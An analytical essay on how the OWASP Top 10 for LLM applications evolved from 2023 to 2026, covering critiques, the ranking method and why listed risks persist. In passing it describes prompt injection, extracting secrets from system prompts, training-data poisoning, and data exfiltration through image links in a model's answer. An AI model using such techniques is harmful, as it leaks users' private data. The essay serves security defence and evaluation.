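A target is useful only if a tool can measure it, and prompt injection is harder to measure than SQL injection. Contrast's rule watched a running Python application and raised an alert when a user's input reached an LLM through OpenAI's official API. An SQL injection alert points to a definite mistake, but a chatbot has to pass the user's text to the model to work. The rule could show a company where it was exposed, which helps if nobody has tracked which applications use an LLM. But it would flag both carefully restricted chatbots and dangerous ones. As Contrast described it, the rule also covered only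 what users typed, not instructions hidden in a web page.

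## 2024 to 2026: newer lists and Williams's view of what awareness cannot fix

Wilson had planned to revise the LLM list every six to twelve months, but the next edition took more than fifteen. OWASP (2024) released it in November 2024 as the list for 2025. In the announcement, Wilson called the first edition "a massive success in raising awareness". Williams had decided in 2013 that raising awareness was not enough for the web list. The project again used brainstorming, votes and feedback to produce the new edition. It also began to take sponsorship, from eleven companies at first, so vendor influence remained a question.

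One of the two new entries, system prompt leakage, concerns the instructions that a developer writes and the application sends to the model with every request. Many developers assumed these instructions stayed hidden, until incidents showed otherwise. If a developer puts a password in them, a user may be able to get the model to repeat it.

The other new entry, vector and embedding weaknesses, covers applications that look up passages related to a question and give them to the model with the question. To find the passages, the application converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. If the search ignores permissions, an employee who asks about pay may get an answer drawn from a colleague's salary letter.

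### Harang's critique

Rich Harang contributed to the first edition but not to the second. In *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, from January 2025, Harang (2025) called the list's existence "a net good", because people may not know that LLMs bring new security risks. He liked the entries on prompt injection and output handling and the advice on excessive agency, but he thought several other entries conflated different threats or recommended defences against the wrong one.

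His clearest example was homomorphic encryption, which OWASP suggested as a defense against the disclosure of sensitive information. This technique lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. A hospital could send encrypted questions to a model on another company's servers, and the company couldn't read them. But OWASP's entry was about people who extract confidential data from a model by asking it questions. They receive readable answers even when the server can't read them, so the encryption doesn't help.

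Harang thought OWASP's entry on data poisoning left out the most important defence, restricting who can change the training data. Cleaning a dataset achieves little if the attacker can contaminate it again the next day. He also thought the entry overlapped too much with the one on the supply chain.

Harang thought the discussion of system prompts was decent but the entry's name was misleading. In his view, the prompt is more or less public, and the danger is that developers rely on its secrecy. OWASP's fourth recommendation was to keep security controls outside the model, and Harang wanted it listed first. He would have divided the new entry on embeddings among three others, and he doubted that misinformation belonged on a list of security risks.

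Harang stressed that this was one person's opinion and that criticising is easier than writing. Still, the mismatched defences are a serious fault in a document that many people use as a guide, because a company that buys encryption against the wrong threat spends money and remains as exposed as before.

### Votes and incidents in 2026

OWASP published the third edition in early August 2026. By then it also had a separate top ten for agentic applications, first published in December 2025, for models that act through tools instead of serving as one component of a program. The ranks in the three editions of the LLM list were:

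| Entry in 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption (2023: model denial of service) | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation (2023: overreliance) | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (2025: system prompt leakage) | none | 7 | 8 |
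| Vector and embedding weaknesses | none | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 2 | 5 | 10 |

For the first time, the ranking combined votes with data on real incidents. OWASP announced only that it had tested expert opinion against thousands of real incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's summary that quotes the document at length, gives votes a weight of three quarters and incidents one quarter, and ReversingLabs gives the same figures. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project had collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for automatic classifiers to assign a category.

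Suppose risk A scores 0.9 in the expert vote and 0.2 in the incident record, while risk B scores 0.7 and 0.9. A's total is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725, and B's is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.75, so B ranks higher although the experts preferred A. With these weights, B overtakes A whenever its lead in the incident record (here 0.7) is more than three times A's lead in the vote (here 0.2).

The project's leaders gave votes more weight than incidents so that one noisy year of data could not outweigh the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. They wanted incidents to change an entry's rank only where the votes and the incident record differed widely. Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident record, so it rose from ninth to seventh. Votes and incidents largely agreed on excessive agency.

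The web list relies more on data, but its makers have the same worry. The 2025 edition used figures on nearly three million applications and a survey of 221 experts. A new entry on programs that handle errors badly came from the survey rather than the data. Brian Glas, one of the project's leaders, told CSO Online that a purely data-driven list "would only be looking into the past".

### What the incident record leaves out

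Prompt injection would not have made the top ten if ranked by incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", meaning that "teams fight injection hard" (quoted in Coker), so fewer successful attacks reach a public database.

That may be right, but the low count could have other explanations. Some victims never notice an attack, and others keep it to themselves, which was Williams's 2002 objection to public databases. Classification can also hide the cause. In a diagram in the 2026 edition, OWASP separates the ways into a system from the factors that make an attack worse and from the final harm. If a hidden instruction makes a model leak a contract, a database with one category per incident may record only the leak. Experts may also overrate prompt injection because it is so well known.

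The low incident count alone can't show that "the defenses are working", as Invicti claims. If many incidents prove that a risk is serious and few prove that people are fighting it, no number of incidents could lower prompt injection's rank. To test Invicti's explanation, OWASP would need to know how many attacks people attempted and what share succeeded, preferably in both well-defended and badly defended applications.

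Advait Patel, who created another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that output handling fell in the ranking because everything above it had become more urgent, "not because output handling got safe". OWASP widened the entry, which now covers programs that automatically fetch whatever a model's answer links to. An attacker can get the model to include an image whose address contains text from the user's conversation, and when the program requests the image, it sends that text to the attacker's server.

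### Which of Harang's points OWASP met

OWASP came closest to agreeing with Harang on system prompts. The renamed entry, hidden context exposure, also covers retrieved documents and descriptions of the model's tools. OWASP tells developers to assume that people can discover all of it, and not to keep passwords in this hidden context or rely on it to control permissions. The new name still emphasizes the exposure, whereas Harang thought the mistake was to expect secrecy.

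Harang wanted security controls outside the model, and this became the theme of the whole edition. OWASP now advises developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to make sure that nothing important breaks when somebody fools it. Others wanted this too, so his critique may not be the reason for the change.

Other points remain unresolved. The entry on embeddings has the same scope as before, and supply chain and poisoning are still separate entries. OWASP still recommends anomaly detection in its entry on poisoning, although Harang doubted that this method could find malicious training data at scale. The entry on unbounded consumption has better advice on its main subject, including spending caps, but still includes model copying, which Harang considered a different problem.

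OWASP answered Williams's doubt about misinformation by arguing that a model's mistakes can go beyond the chat window, where they may mislead one reader. If the model's answer triggers an action in another system, nobody may read it first. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that invents a vulnerability and files an urgent report, which takes up three hours of an engineer's time. The harm is real, but no attacker is involved, so it is still debatable whether this is a security problem or an ordinary fault.

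### Williams on why listed risks persist

In 2026 Williams gave several interviews about the web list and application security. Unite.AI, a website about artificial intelligence, asked him why the same risks keep appearing on the list. He answered that awareness doesn't fix incentives or complexity, and that companies count scans and closed tickets instead of measuring whether they have reduced their exposure. In 2013 he had called the list a first step but said less about why companies didn't do more.

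Counting tickets can mislead even an honest manager. A team may close 500 minor tickets in three months and leave open the one flaw that exposes every customer's records. Its report will look better than one from a team that spent those three months working on that flaw.

In comments to CSO Online in February, Williams used broken access control as an example of the complexity. It was second on his list in 2003 and is first on the 2025 web list. Williams said developers build their own checks, adding one whenever a new function needs it, and that "almost nobody tests access control". The article also appeared on longform.social as *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list*.

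He estimated that a typical application has a hundred endpoints (the addresses at which it accepts requests) and may have twenty kinds of user, which makes 2,000 combinations to check. Most companies scan as an ordinary user and perhaps as an administrator, which covers at most 200 combinations. A manager who counts scans would record the application as tested even though at least 1,800 combinations had not been checked. Williams's figures are rough, but the number of combinations grows with every added function or role, and awareness does not reduce it.

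He returned to the subject in April in the Cybersecurity Today episode *AI-Powered AppSec, OWASP Origins, and Anthropic's "Mythos" Model*. According to the episode's notes, he said that many common vulnerabilities had persisted despite years of maturity models, which grade how developed an organisation's security practices are. The conversation began with Mythos, an AI model that is very good at finding unknown flaws, and turned to why finding more flaws helps only if companies also get better at fixing them.

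Williams recommended feedback during development, evidence that defences work, and monitoring of the running application. Contrast sells the monitoring and much of the evidence, so he had a commercial interest in these recommendations. But his diagnosis doesn't depend on that interest. The decline of CSRF suggests that safer defaults can work where awareness fails, without anybody buying runtime protection.

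Williams told Smith in September that what an AI agent can do matters more than whether somebody can trick its model (Smith, 2026, *OWASP Founder Jeff Williams*).

### Whether the diagnosis fits the LLM list

Williams seems not to have said whether his explanation for the web list also applies to the LLM list, so what follows is inference. Prompt injection is a poor test of that explanation because it still has no dependable fix, so even a company with perfect incentives and a simple application would have the problem. Developers have had a dependable fix for SQL injection for decades, so incentives and complexity are plausible reasons that it persists.

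Output handling is a better test, because developers know how to stop a browser from running a script in a model's answer. If the flaw is still common in new applications, the cause is probably not that developers don't know how to fix it. Excessive agency also fits Williams's explanation fairly well. A company can give a model fewer permissions, but then the model can do less of the work the company bought it to do. Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software company Lumenize, objects to the advice on security grounds. He told ReversingLabs that a system needs agency to find and repair its own weaknesses. Whether or not he is right, a developer who reads the entry still has reasons to leave the permissions as they are.

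The complaint about counting the wrong things also applies to OWASP. In its announcement of the 2026 edition, OWASP cited 10,000 downloads in 48 hours and more than 30,000 members on LinkedIn. These figures measure attention, which is reasonable to report for an awareness document, but they don't show that anyone's application became safer.

The ranks don't measure whether the warnings worked either. Prompt injection has come first in all three editions, but some risk always has to come first. Suppose that prompt injection could do serious harm in 60 of every 100 LLM applications in 2023 and the next worst problem in 40, and that by 2026 the figures had fallen to 12 and 8. Prompt injection would still rank first, although it had become a fifth as common. It would also rank first if the figures had risen to 90 and 70.

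This weakens one argument for Williams's view of the web list. A list of ten always has ten entries, so broken access control could have become much rarer since 2003 and still be there because nothing else displaced it. Testers keep finding these flaws in new applications, which is better evidence for his complaint, but it doesn't show whether they find them less often than before.

To measure progress, OWASP would have to apply the same test to comparable applications every few years and publish the share that fails. The incident record is not yet a substitute, even if OWASP repeats the exercise in the same way, because the number of incidents also depends on how many applications are in use. If incidents doubled while applications quadrupled, the rate per application would have halved.
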